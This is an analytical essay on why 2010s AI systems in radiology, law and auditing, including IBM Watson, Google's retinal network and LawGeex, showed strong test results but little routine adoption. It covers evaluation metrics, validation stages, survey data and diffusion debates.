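# Why impressive AI demonstrations in medicine, law and accounting did not become routine practice in the 2010s

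## What a demonstration shows and what counts as routine use

In the 2010s, companies and researchers reported that artificial intelligence (AI) systems could match or beat doctors and lawyers on particular tasks, and large audit firms announced that AI would change how they check company accounts. Few of these systems came into routine use during the decade. To explain why, it helps to separate what a test of a system shows from what counts as routine use by a profession.

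### The systems

A demonstration here means a public showing or reported test of a system under conditions its maker chose. The best-known one of the decade was televised in February 2011, when Watson, a question-answering computer built by IBM, beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with $77,147 against $24,000 and $21,600. According to IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion*, the machine ran hundreds of algorithms on each clue, and its confidence rose as more of them independently reached the same answer. It buzzed in only when its confidence passed a set level, and the whole process took about three seconds. It also wrongly answered "Toronto" in the category US Cities. IBM then took the Watson name into medicine, finance and other fields, sometimes with quite different technology. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson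 Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reported that the cancer-treatment version relied on advice entered by human specialists.

From 2016 the striking results came from deep learning, in which a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable parameters, learns from labelled examples. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained such a network at Google on 128,175 photographs of the retina to find diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, at a stage that calls for referral or closer follow-up. In 2017 Esteva and colleagues reported a network that classified skin lesions about as well as 21 dermatologists. They had 129,450 images but compared the network with doctors on 376 of them, according to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024).

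In law, LawGeex, an Israeli company that sells contract-review software, tested its text classifier against 20 experienced corporate lawyers on five non-disclosure agreements. LawGeex's *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals* (2018) reported that the software spotted risks with 94% accuracy, compared with an average of 85% for the lawyers. The lawyers' individual scores ranged from 67% to 94%. The software took 26 seconds, while the lawyers took 92 minutes on average.

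Audit firms mostly talked about audit data analytics, which is software that searches a client's accounting data for patterns and anomalies. Auditors traditionally examine a sample of transactions and draw conclusions about the rest, so software that reads a much larger share of them is appealing. In March 2016, IBM and the accounting firm KPMG announced "plans to apply" Watson to KPMG's services, including auditing (KPMG and IBM, 2016). The announcement described what the technology could do for auditors but contained no test results.

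### How to read the scores

Any scored test needs a reference standard, meaning the answers that count as correct. For the retina network, the standard was the majority verdict of seven or eight ophthalmologists who looked at the same photographs. A high score therefore meant close agreement with that panel, but the photographs could not show whether patients would keep their sight.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a system flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. A system that flags everybody has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so neither number means much without the other. Most of these systems produce a score for each case, and someone has to choose how high a score triggers an alert. With a lower threshold, the system catches more true cases but raises more false alarms.

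AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Gulshan and colleagues reported 0.991 on their main test set.

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. Computer scientists and legal technologists call it "precision" and call sensitivity "recall". The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

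These numbers can differ widely for a single system, as the retina network shows. The sensitivity and specificity below come from Gulshan and colleagues, whose main test set had referable disease in 7.8% of its gradable images. The other rows are calculated from these figures.

| | High-specificity threshold | High-sensitivity threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 90.3% | 97.5% |
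| Specificity | 98.1% | 93.4% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) at 7.8% prevalence | 80% | 55% |
| Positive predictive value if prevalence were 1% | 32% | 13% |
| F-measure at 7.8% prevalence | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Even with an AUC of 0.991, nearly half the alerts at the more cautious threshold would be false. If only one image in a hundred showed the disease, about seven in eight alerts would be false.

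The contract test has a similar problem. Prism Legal, a legal-technology site, pointed out that LawGeex's "accuracy" was an F-measure, which combines missed risks and false alarms into one figure. A system could score 94% by missing 11% of the risks and raising no false alarms, or by finding every risk while 11% of its flags were spurious. A client would probably mind the first much more, but the press release gave only the combined figure.

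AUC is also limited, because it measures how well a model ranks cases but not whether its predicted probabilities are right. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital during or after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, EuroSCORE's AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. By the end of that period it predicted an average death rate of 7.6%, but only 2.8% of patients died.

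### The ladder of evidence

Medical researchers have been the most explicit about the order in which evidence should accumulate. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) sets out six stages, from a first test on old data to surveillance after deployment. Most of the scheme is not specific to medicine. Developers can test a contract classifier on another company's contracts, or run an audit tool on this year's accounts while the auditors work without it.

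A demonstration shows that a system can do a task at least once, under conditions its maker chose. This refutes the claim that the task is impossible, but it doesn't show how much the result depended on the choice of task, cases and opponents. The conditions can also favour the machine's human opponents. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who collaborated on the LawGeex study, argued that it may have understated the software's advantage because the lawyers gave the contracts undivided attention, which they can seldom do at work. The study used only five contracts, too few to establish whether she was right.

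A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, useful mainly because rival groups can run their systems on the same items. Gulshan and colleagues used one called Messidor-2, a public collection of French retinal photographs. Esteva and colleagues did not use a benchmark, and nobody could reproduce their result because they released neither their training nor their test images, as *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* (2019) pointed out. A benchmark can show that one system outscores another on those items, but people have to work out separately how good a score the job requires.

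In **internal validation**, developers test the system on data held back from training but drawn from the same source. This shows whether a model has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether it has learned some quirk of the source, because the held-back data share the quirk. Van Calster and colleagues describe a network for detecting hip fractures in X-rays that scored an AUC of 0.78 on held-back images. The score fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients matched on age, sex, pain and similar characteristics, and to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when they also matched the cases on hospital details such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order.

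The next step is **external validation**, which tests a model on data from places or times that the developer did not use, ideally with independent people running the test. The French photographs served this purpose too, since the training images came from the United States and India. Sensitivity at the high-specificity threshold fell modestly, from 90.3% on the main test set to 87.0% on the French photographs, though the developers ran both tests. Drops are often larger. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease whose median AUC was 0.76 on the data used to build them and 0.64 on outside data. About a third of that fall arose because the new patients resembled one another more, which makes them harder for any model to rank. Many models are never externally validated, and *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025) found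 external validation in only a third of the studies it reviewed. Even a good external result covers one place at one time, and Van Calster and colleagues call it "only a snapshot".

**Silent trial.** In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases, but its output is hidden from the people making the decisions. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe one at a children's hospital in Toronto in *The silent trial*. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery, and it had an AUC of 0.90 on held-back data. Its AUC was 0.50 on 523 new kidney scans between August and December 2020. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was zero.

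The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and differed in which kidney was affected, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main problem was the image format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the AUC rose to 0.85 once the team saved the new images as JPEGs. More testing on the original data would not have revealed the problem.

Silent trials remain uncommon and loosely defined. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical scores such as AUC, and far fewer checked the system's output against what had happened in the clinic. Even a thorough silent trial cannot show whether clinicians would trust, ignore or misread the output, because they never see it.

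In a prospective trial, professionals see the system's output and act on it, and researchers measure what changes. In the strongest design, researchers randomly assign which patients or clinicians get the system. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models inside hospital records, argues that the ultimate test is whether introducing a model changes a clinical or operational outcome, and that another accuracy curve cannot replace that test. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 randomised trials and found positive primary results in 81% of them. That is encouraging, although teams probably run and publish trials mainly for systems that already look promising. Trial results are also a weaker guide for a hospital whose staff and patients differ from those who took part.

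The ladder ranks evidence by strength, but products do not have to climb it before they go on sale. Fewer than 10% of the AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration are supported by a prospective trial, according to *Transforming sepsis management* (2025).

### Purchase, pilot and reliance

Routine use is the last stage, when ordinary professionals rely on the system in ordinary cases. Several weaker things can be mistaken for it.

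Buying or licensing a system gives an organisation the right to run it and shows that someone with a budget expected it to be useful. In a pilot, a chosen group uses the system for a limited time, typically with enthusiasts among the users and the maker's staff on call. Reliance starts when people work differently because of the output, for example when a lawyer reads closely only the clauses that the software marks. To establish reliance, one would need to know the share of eligible cases that go through the system and how often its output changes what the professional does.

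Public claims seldom come in that form. IBM has written that roughly 70% of global finance institutions "use Watson". That count could include a bank where every analyst consults the system daily, or one where a single department runs a chatbot on it. KPMG's agreement with IBM was even weaker evidence, since it only announced an intention. In a brochure for Clara, its audit software platform, KPMG described AI as a future addition: the product was "ready to integrate future innovations, like cognitive and artificial intelligence".

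Regulators who inspect audits are better placed to judge. In January 2017 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), placed British firms "at the forefront" of developing and using data analytics, but reported in the same notice, *UK audit firms can do more to support roll-out...*, that use was "not yet widespread". Both statements can be true, because a firm can have an advanced tool at headquarters that few of its audit teams use.

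### The argument from test to use

The step from "it beats professionals on a test" to "professionals will use it" looks short. Written out, it needs at least five premises:

1. The test measures the ability that the maker claims for the system.
2. The score carries over to the place and time of use.
3. The tested task fits the job, and the people who do the job perform better with the system.
4. Someone will answer for the system's errors, and regulators accept its output.
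5. The gain is worth its cost to whoever pays.

Therefore, professionals will use the system.

In 2016, the retina network had reasonable support for the first premise from the panel of ophthalmologists and some support for the second from the French photographs. On the third, Gulshan and colleagues wrote that further research was needed to determine whether the algorithm was feasible in the clinic and would improve care. Their tests did not address liability or payment, and no rung of the ladder would have. Evidence on those two premises has to come from laws, insurance terms and budgets, so a system could pass every scientific test and still go unused.

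Any of the five premises can fail while the other four hold, so it makes sense to examine each one separately, using cases where both the design of the test and the later history of the system are on record. Those cases also have to settle whether the argument predicts which systems will be adopted or only states when adoption is justified. If it is a prediction, systems that fail a premise should go unused, yet American hospitals widely adopted a sepsis-warning model that, as Kwong and colleagues note, performed poorly on external validation. Perhaps, then, the premises are only conditions for justified adoption, and buyers can and do adopt systems that don't meet them.

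## How far adoption lagged behind the claims in the 2010s

The 2010s were a fair trial of the prediction that AI systems which performed well on tests would come into routine use. Several people gave dates or probabilities for this, and professional bodies, regulators and researchers later counted who was using which tools. The counts are rough, and some began only after the decade ended, but use fell far short of the predictions in all three professions.

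### Radiology

The best-known forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies deep learning. At a conference in 2016 he compared radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, to a coyote already over the edge of a cliff. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because deep learning would obviously do better than them in five years. He then added that "it might be ten years", which the podcast Data Skeptic quotes but most retellings omit.

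The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that nobody on stage objected. He rightly separates the prediction from the advice. The prediction concerned what software would be able to do. The advice also assumed that hospitals would then use the software instead of people, which takes most of the later steps in the argument for granted. It left no room for delay either. An American doctor who started specialist training in 2016 would have finished in about 2021, so if hospitals followed the advice and the software came late, they would already be short of radiologists.

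Hospital managers also expected quick change. AuntMinnie's *Interest surges in AI for radiology* describes a December 2017 survey in which about a quarter of hospital radiology departments had adopted machine learning, and most hospitals and imaging centres planned to use it before 2020. Only 133 people answered, and 45% of them directed radiology departments, so the answers probably reflect purchasing plans better than daily work.

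In April and May 2020, Bibb Allen and colleagues at the American College of Radiology (ACR) surveyed radiologists about their use of AI. Ridley's *What's keeping radiologists from adopting AI?* reports that 1,861 people responded and that 493, or 33.5%, used AI in their practice. That percentage is correct only if about 1,470 people answered the question about use. Users made up 26% of all respondents.

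Radiologists who used AI also made fairly limited use of it. Of these users, 94% said the AI performed inconsistently and about 95% would not trust it to run on its own, although most were satisfied with it overall. The ACR Bulletin (2021) reports that more of them used algorithms they had built themselves than used any single commercial product. Among non-users, about 72% had no plans to buy AI and 80% saw no benefit in it.

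Insurance claims avoid the problem of self-reporting, because clinics must file them to be paid. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 11 billion American claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for AI-specific billing codes. They found 16 billable AI procedures, at a time when the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 500 AI devices.

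| AI procedure | Billable since | Claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blood flow in the coronary arteries, from CT scans | 2018 | 67,306 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, from retinal photographs | 2021 | 15,097 |
| Plaque in the coronary arteries, from CT scans | 2021 | 4,459 |
| Liver tissue, from MRI scans | 2021 | 2,428 |
| The other 12 procedures together | 2022–2023 | 2,220 |

Roughly one claim in 120,000 was for AI, and two procedures accounted for nine-tenths of those AI claims. AI claims appeared in 71% of postal areas with an academic hospital, compared with 9% of those without.

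These counts provide almost no information about how much the procedures were used in the 2010s, because 15 of the 16 became billable only in 2021 or later. Wu and colleagues also left out any code that covers both AI and older methods, which excludes mammography software and much of the rest of radiology. Hospitals pay for some AI through software subscriptions that never generate a claim, and the database holds perhaps 40% of American claims, mostly for privately insured people under 65. The true total must be several times higher, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher for AI to be an ordinary part of American medicine. The procedures with one claim or none were clearly not in routine use among the patients in the database.

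Radiologists have prospered. Their average pay in the United States was $571,000 in 2025 and demand for them was growing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. American programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology training places that year, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts the forecast with a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, but this is weaker evidence because technicians operate the scanners and Hinton had made no forecast about them.

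AI use has grown at the same time. In a 2018 survey of European Society of Radiology members, 20% of 675 respondents were using AI, as cited in *Knowledge, Attitudes, Perceptions, and Practices Related to Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*. *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* (Becker, Kotter and colleagues, 2022) found that 276 of 690 respondents, or 40%, had used it in the clinic. *Impact of AI on radiology* reports a figure of 48% of 572 respondents by early 2024, though only 2% of the members contacted had replied, and people interested in AI were probably more likely to reply. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Kay Wu, 2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue, and some that draft a preliminary interpretation.

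AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he put the error in timing at about a factor of three, which would move the date to around 2031. His accounts of the prediction also differ. In 2016 he said that deep learning would "do better" than radiologists, which is a claim about ability. In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he recalled predicting that radiologists would no longer be reading scans, which is a claim about practice. The claim about practice has clearly failed so far, even at the ten-year limit, while the claim about ability has proved much more accurate.

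### Law

In January 2020, *Lawyers Slowly Adopting Artificial Intelligence Legal Software*, a blog post from MyCase, which sells software to law firms, predicted that at least half of all lawyers would use AI tools daily within three to four years. The post cited LawGeex's test on five non-disclosure agreements as part of its evidence for this prediction.

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest American lawyers' organisation, surveys lawyers every year about the technology they use. In 2018, 10% reported using AI tools, according to Peer to Peer Magazine (2019). Above the Law's *The Future Is Now* (2019) reports that 8% said their firms used them in 2019, and the figure for 2020 was 7%, according to Lawyers Mutual's *AI is AWOL in ABA Legal Tech Survey*. Changes of a point or two may be noise, but there is no sign of growth. By 2023, when MyCase's forecast began to fall due, the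 figure was 11%. It jumped to 30% in the 2024 survey of 512 lawyers, according to LawNext's *ABA Tech Survey Finds Growing Adoption of AI in Legal Practice* (2025).

Large law firms led in AI use throughout. In 2019, 26% of lawyers at firms with 100 or more lawyers reported AI use, against 4% of solo practitioners. The figure for firms of 10 to 49 lawyers was zero, lower than for much smaller firms, which suggests that some subgroups were too small to give reliable figures.

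Lawyers gave practical reasons for hesitating to adopt AI tools. In 2019, 51% were concerned about accuracy, 48% about reliability and 46% about the cost of adoption. Fewer mentioned the time needed to learn the tools (37%) or the difficulty of changing how the firm worked (31%). In 2020 accuracy was still the most common concern, at 35%, followed by cost at 33%. A member of the ABA centre that commissioned the survey said the available products had not yet proved consistently able to deliver what vendors promised.

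In 2019, 35% of lawyers thought AI would be mainstream in the profession within five years. According to the ABA Journal, in 2024, 13% thought it already was, and 45% expected it to be within the next three years.

The International Legal Technology Association (ILTA) surveyed firms instead of individual lawyers, and its 2019 results suggest wider adoption. Artificial Lawyer's *ILTA Survey* (2019) reports that 10% of 537 firms had at least one AI tool "in production" and another 7% were piloting one. A quarter were researching the options, and 54% were not pursuing AI. The often-quoted 17% combines use with pilots, and the 10% includes any firm that had a tool, whether or not its lawyers relied on it.

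### Accounting

The number people repeated about accountants was 94%. It comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and Oxford machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated how susceptible 702 American occupations were to computerisation. The 94% is their estimate of that susceptibility for accountants and auditors, though it is easily misread as the chance that they would lose their jobs.

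Frey and Osborne first held a workshop with machine-learning researchers and labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt surest about. An occupation counted as automatable if the computer-controlled equipment of the day could do all its tasks, given enough data. They then took nine characteristics of each occupation from a US government database, such as originality, negotiation and manual dexterity, which they considered hard to automate. A statistical classifier learned how these characteristics related to the labels and gave every occupation a probability of being automatable. Accounting's 94% therefore means that its nine scores closely resembled those of the jobs the researchers had labelled automatable.

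The classifier's AUC was about 0.89, but it was measured against the researchers' own opinions, and no automated occupation was available to check those opinions against. Frey and Osborne gave a horizon of "perhaps a decade or two" and wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. Low adoption in 2019 doesn't refute them, though it does count against anyone who used the 94% as a forecast of adoption.

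Audit firms' leaders made bolder claims about timing. In 2016 Deloitte's chief executive, Cathy Engelbert, said the profession would probably change more in the next five or six years than in the previous 30. *An Exploratory Study into the Use of Audit Data Analytics* (Eilifsen, Kinserdal and colleagues, 2020) quotes her prediction, but found only limited use of such analytics in Norwegian audits.

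*The Use of Data Analytics in the Audit of Financial Statements* (2017), by the UK regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, examined 19 examples of audit data analytics at the six largest British firms, all from audits of 2015 accounts. Sixteen came from the 109 audits the regulator was already inspecting, and firms nominated the other three to demonstrate a particular tool. The inspectors chose the examples to cover a range of tools, so 16 out of 109 is not an adoption rate, and if anything the 19 would tend to show analytics at its best.

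All six firms had routinely used software for years to test journal entries, the individual bookkeeping records that a fraudster might alter, to meet a specific requirement in auditing standards. Only one firm routinely used analytics in the other areas that inspectors usually examine. The inspectors were surprised that firms that had invested so heavily in the tools could not reliably say how much their teams used them. Some firms logged who had opened a program, but not whether it had produced any audit evidence. One firm's public report described a tool as "launched", but the firm later told the inspectors that the tool was still a pilot.

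CPA Canada, the national accountants' body, surveyed 394 auditors, about half of them partners. Eilifsen and colleagues report that 20% had used advanced analytics, a figure that would include anyone who had tried them once. Large firms used more analytics than small ones, but mainly to corroborate evidence they had gathered in other ways.

The Financial Reporting Council's *The use of Technology in the audit of financial statements* (2020), published three years after the FRC's first review, reported that analytics had become routine at the largest UK firms. Inspectors now expected to see it used beyond journal testing in most audits of listed companies and other public-interest entities. But the FRC's definition of analytics excluded AI and machine learning, which were still largely at the research or pilot stage. So most of what the firms had promised and delivered by 2020 did not involve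 AI.

### What the surveys counted

All of these figures depend on what respondents took AI to mean. Allen and colleagues suspected that some radiologists had counted as AI the computer-aided detection software for mammograms that predates deep learning. Breast imaging was the most common use reported, so the true figure for newer AI may have been well under a third.

In law, by contrast, surveys probably understated the use of AI. In the ABA's 2019 survey, 49% of lawyers had used legal analytics, software that looks for patterns in court records and similar data, but only 8% said that their firms used AI. Some analytics products contain machine learning, so many lawyers probably did not think of those products as AI. Bloomberg Law's *State of Legal Operations and Legal Technology Spotlighted* (2019) reports on an April 2019 survey of nearly 500 people at law firms and company legal departments,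 about a quarter of whom were not sure whether they used AI. *AI Tech Use Is Common, But Do Lawyers Understand It?* (2020) reports that most respondents to Bloomberg Law's 2020 survey used technology that probably contained AI, yet only a third knew of any AI at their organisation.

This undercounting makes the ABA's 8% far too low as a measure of machine learning's reach in law offices. The low figures are still the better guide to how the forecasts turned out, because the claims of the 2010s were about software that would take over work requiring professional judgement, such as finding the risks in a contract. A lawyer who doesn't know that a search tool ranks its results by machine learning has not handed over that kind of work.

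Even the same survey answers can produce different adoption totals. Artificial Lawyer reported 17%, while LawNext's *ILTA 2019 Tech Survey Shows AI Adoption Slow But Cloud Move Quickening* (2019) reported about 20% because it included a further 4% of firms that had a group testing AI tools.

### Failure or slow diffusion

The two outlets also disagreed about what the ILTA survey meant. LawNext called adoption slow. Artificial Lawyer called the finding that 54% of firms were not pursuing AI "real progress", because the position in 2016 had been much worse. It also argued that the potential market was small, because contract-analysis software is worthwhile on jobs with tens of thousands of pages, and clients give those jobs to a limited number of very large firms. On that view, most of the 537 firms were never likely customers, and much higher adoption would have been odd.

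In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing a method from developing useful products, and both from adoption and diffusion, in which people and organisations take up the products and rearrange their work around them. They argue that faster invention does little to speed up the later stages, because those depend on how quickly people, organisations and laws change. Their main precedent is electricity, since factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work to suit them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slowest where errors are dangerous. If they are right, the gap between claims and adoption in the 2010s was normal, and the forecasts were wrong.

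Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubt that the precedent holds. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), they replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that chatbots had already spread quickly, even in medicine, because individual professionals could start using them without waiting for their institutions. The jump from 11% to 30% in a single year in the ABA's figures supports this, as does the finding in Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) that all 40 large firms which gave details used legal AI tools in 2025. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that many people who say they use generative AI use it rarely, so it accounted for at most a few per cent of working hours. The ABA and Bloomberg Law figures do not measure hours of use.

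The dispute is hard to settle from one survey, because a useful tool that is spreading slowly and a poor tool that people have rejected can both have 8% adoption. If slow diffusion is the explanation, the same kind of tool should keep gaining users in later years as organisations adjust to it.

Audit analytics fits that pattern well. The tools existed in 2015 but few teams used them, and by 2020 they were routine. The FRC attributes much of the rise to firms writing the tools into their audit methods and giving teams training and support, which is the kind of slow rearrangement that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Radiology fits the pattern moderately well, if the European surveys are reliable despite their changing samples and low response rates.

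Lawyers' use of AI was flat or falling from 2018 to 2020 and had barely moved by 2023. Growth came after the arrival of general-purpose language models that could draft and summarise, so the later boom is poor evidence that the contract classifiers of the 2010s had only needed more time. The small market that Artificial Lawyer described may explain part of the plateau. Even so, reported AI use among lawyers at large firms, the natural customers, fell from 26% in 2019 to 17% in 2020, though the samples may be too small to support a firm conclusion.

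Slow diffusion also explains less than it seems to when people have considered a tool and rejected it. More time for hospitals to reorganise would not have changed the minds of the radiologists who saw no benefit in AI in 2020 unless the products, or the evidence for them, had also improved.

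## Validation of the claimed ability

The radiologists who saw no benefit in AI in 2020 were judging products that often had little evidence behind them. To justify using a system, a test must first measure the ability the maker claims, and the tests of the best-known systems of the 2010s fell short in different ways. IBM judged its cancer adviser by how often it agreed with doctors, which is a poor measure of good treatment. LawGeex compared its software with lawyers on very few contracts and on a narrow version of contract review. A sepsis model made by Epic, a health-records company, included doctors' antibiotic orders among its inputs, which partly revealed the diagnosis it was meant to predict. KPMG announced its plans for Watson without any test.

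### Watson and agreement with doctors

IBM ran two cancer projects under the Watson name. The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston hired IBM to build the Oncology Expert Advisor. Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped IBM train a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to other hospitals.

The MD Anderson system was supposed to read patients' records alongside the medical literature and advise cancer doctors elsewhere, so that their patients would get MD Anderson's standard of care. According to the trade magazine CIO, the hospital signed its first contract with IBM in June 2012 and extended it 12 times. The project began with one type of leukaemia, took on five more after eight months and added lung cancer two years later. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures*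 (2017) reported that it cost $62.1 million. IBM received about $39 million, and most of the rest went to the consulting firm PwC.

University auditors found that MD Anderson had spent nearly all of this without its board's approval. The fees were consistently just below the amount that would have required approval, according to the medical-equipment news site DOTmed. But the auditors examined only contracts and procurement, and they said the audit was not an opinion on the system's science or capabilities.

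Selanikio wrote in *The Shaming of Watson* that the audit found fault with everything except Watson. That reads too much into the audit, which did not examine Watson. Selanikio's evidence is a line in which hospital staff told the auditors that an internal lung cancer pilot had reached an accuracy near 90%. IBM also cited this figure in its defence. The line doesn't define a correct answer, and the same staff advised that the system needed significant updating before further testing.

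By September 2016 no other hospital had piloted the Watson system, and MD Anderson's own doctors were not using it in clinical care. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the agreement then in force, which prohibited using Watson to treat patients except for testing. The pilots had run on ClinicStation, the hospital's old records system, which MD Anderson replaced with Epic's software in 2016. Nobody connected Watson to the new software. An IBM spokesperson nevertheless called the project a success and said the hospital could probably have deployed it.

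The change of records system can't be the whole explanation, because some problems came earlier. Lynda Chin, who led the project, said in the investigation that Scientific American reprinted that her team spent many hours trying to get Watson to process the acronyms, shorthand and errors in doctors' notes. She also thought that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to show which kinds of patient responded to which treatment.

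Watson for Oncology got further. A hospital entered a patient's details, and the software returned a list of treatments, marked green for recommended, orange for worth considering and red for avoid. It also searched for relevant studies to display beside its advice, but the advice came from training by Sloan Kettering's doctors.

Reporters watched one training session at which three oncologists and five IBM engineers worked on bladder cancer. For patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, little evidence separated the options, but the doctors still had to choose colours. The training took no account of which patients lived longer. Even if it had worked perfectly, it would have reproduced the hospital's preferences. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience was the next best thing to randomised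 trials.

The training set was also small. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes parts of two internal presentations from the summer of 2017 by Andrew Norden, then deputy health chief of IBM Watson Health. The number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. One or two doctors had trained the system for each cancer, using hypothetical patients.

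Sloan Kettering said the developers had started with real patients' histories, but IBM switched to invented cases because standards of care were changing quickly and old records reflect old treatments. That is a reasonable defence of the method, which some experts told STAT could work if the invented patients resembled real ones. It does not excuse how IBM described the product. In February 2017 the company's website referred to "thousands of historical cases", and in 2018 a senior vice president said that Watson had taken in all of Sloan Kettering's historic patients and results. IBM continued to claim that it had trained the system on real patients' data, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

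To show that Watson for Oncology worked, IBM and its customers mostly ran concordance studies, which compare the software's advice with doctors' decisions for the same patients. The results varied widely. Doctors at a Danish hospital agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects higher rates from elsewhere. Agreement with a panel of specialists in India ranged from 81% for colon cancer to 96.4% for lung cancer. In a Thai study of 590 cases, agreement was about 80% overall but only 56% for one group of cervical cancer patients.

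These percentages measure agreement with doctors rather than accuracy, and much of the variation has nothing to do with whether the advice was good. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* found agreement in 121 of 165 lung cancer cases at a Chinese centre, or 73.3%. In 28 of the 44 mismatches, doctors had used one of two drugs that China had approved but the United States had not, so Watson did not offer them. Counting those 28 cases as matches would raise agreement to 90% without any change in the software.

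Measured agreement also depends on what counts as a match. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted agreement when the doctors' choice appeared in either of Watson's two favourable categories. A system that puts more treatments in these categories will agree with doctors more often, even if it is less help in choosing among them. A Dutch protocol, *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, rejected yes-or-no agreement for this kind of software and proposed scoring each treatment from −2 to +2 against Dutch guidelines.

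Even with better scoring, a concordance study that uses doctors as the reference standard counts every improvement on their judgement as an error. A hospital would most want a second opinion when its doctors are wrong. A Dutch company working with IBM told STAT that it wanted to know whether the system would challenge doctors' thinking and was not interested in agreement.

High agreement can also mean that doctors deferred to the software. At a hospital in Mongolia's capital with no cancer specialists, doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. That rate is not evidence that Watson helped patients, because no one at the hospital had the specialist training to judge its suggestions. Watson may well have done more good there than anywhere else, since the alternative was treatment by generalists.

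A better test would have followed patients or asked independent specialists to judge the advice without knowing where it came from. IBM had run no clinical trial. In public, Norden compared demands for one to demanding a randomised trial of parachutes, but in a June 2017 presentation he warned IBM's managers that a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best" because the product was already on sale. He also wrote that the design of the concordance studies made negative findings unlikely. This is strong evidence about the studies because it comes from a senior doctor at IBM who had reason to want the product to succeed.

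The presentations also included an example that made headlines, in which Watson recommended chemotherapy with the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. The drug's label warns against giving it to patients with serious bleeding. Sloan Kettering believed that the recommendation came from system testing and did not concern a real patient, and the presentations did not mention any harm to patients. The example therefore would not be a fair way to estimate how often bad advice reached clinics.

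A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida complained to IBM that the hospital couldn't use the product for most cases and had bought it partly for marketing.

IBM replied that it had issued 11 software releases in the previous year, some of which added national guidelines, and that 230 hospitals used the product. Neither point addresses the criticism of the studies. By 2018 more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or scaled back their Watson cancer projects, according to the trade magazine MM+M, and IBM's health division was unprofitable despite nearly $1 billion in revenue. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the division's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. The sale covered many other products, so it is only weak evidence about the cancer adviser.

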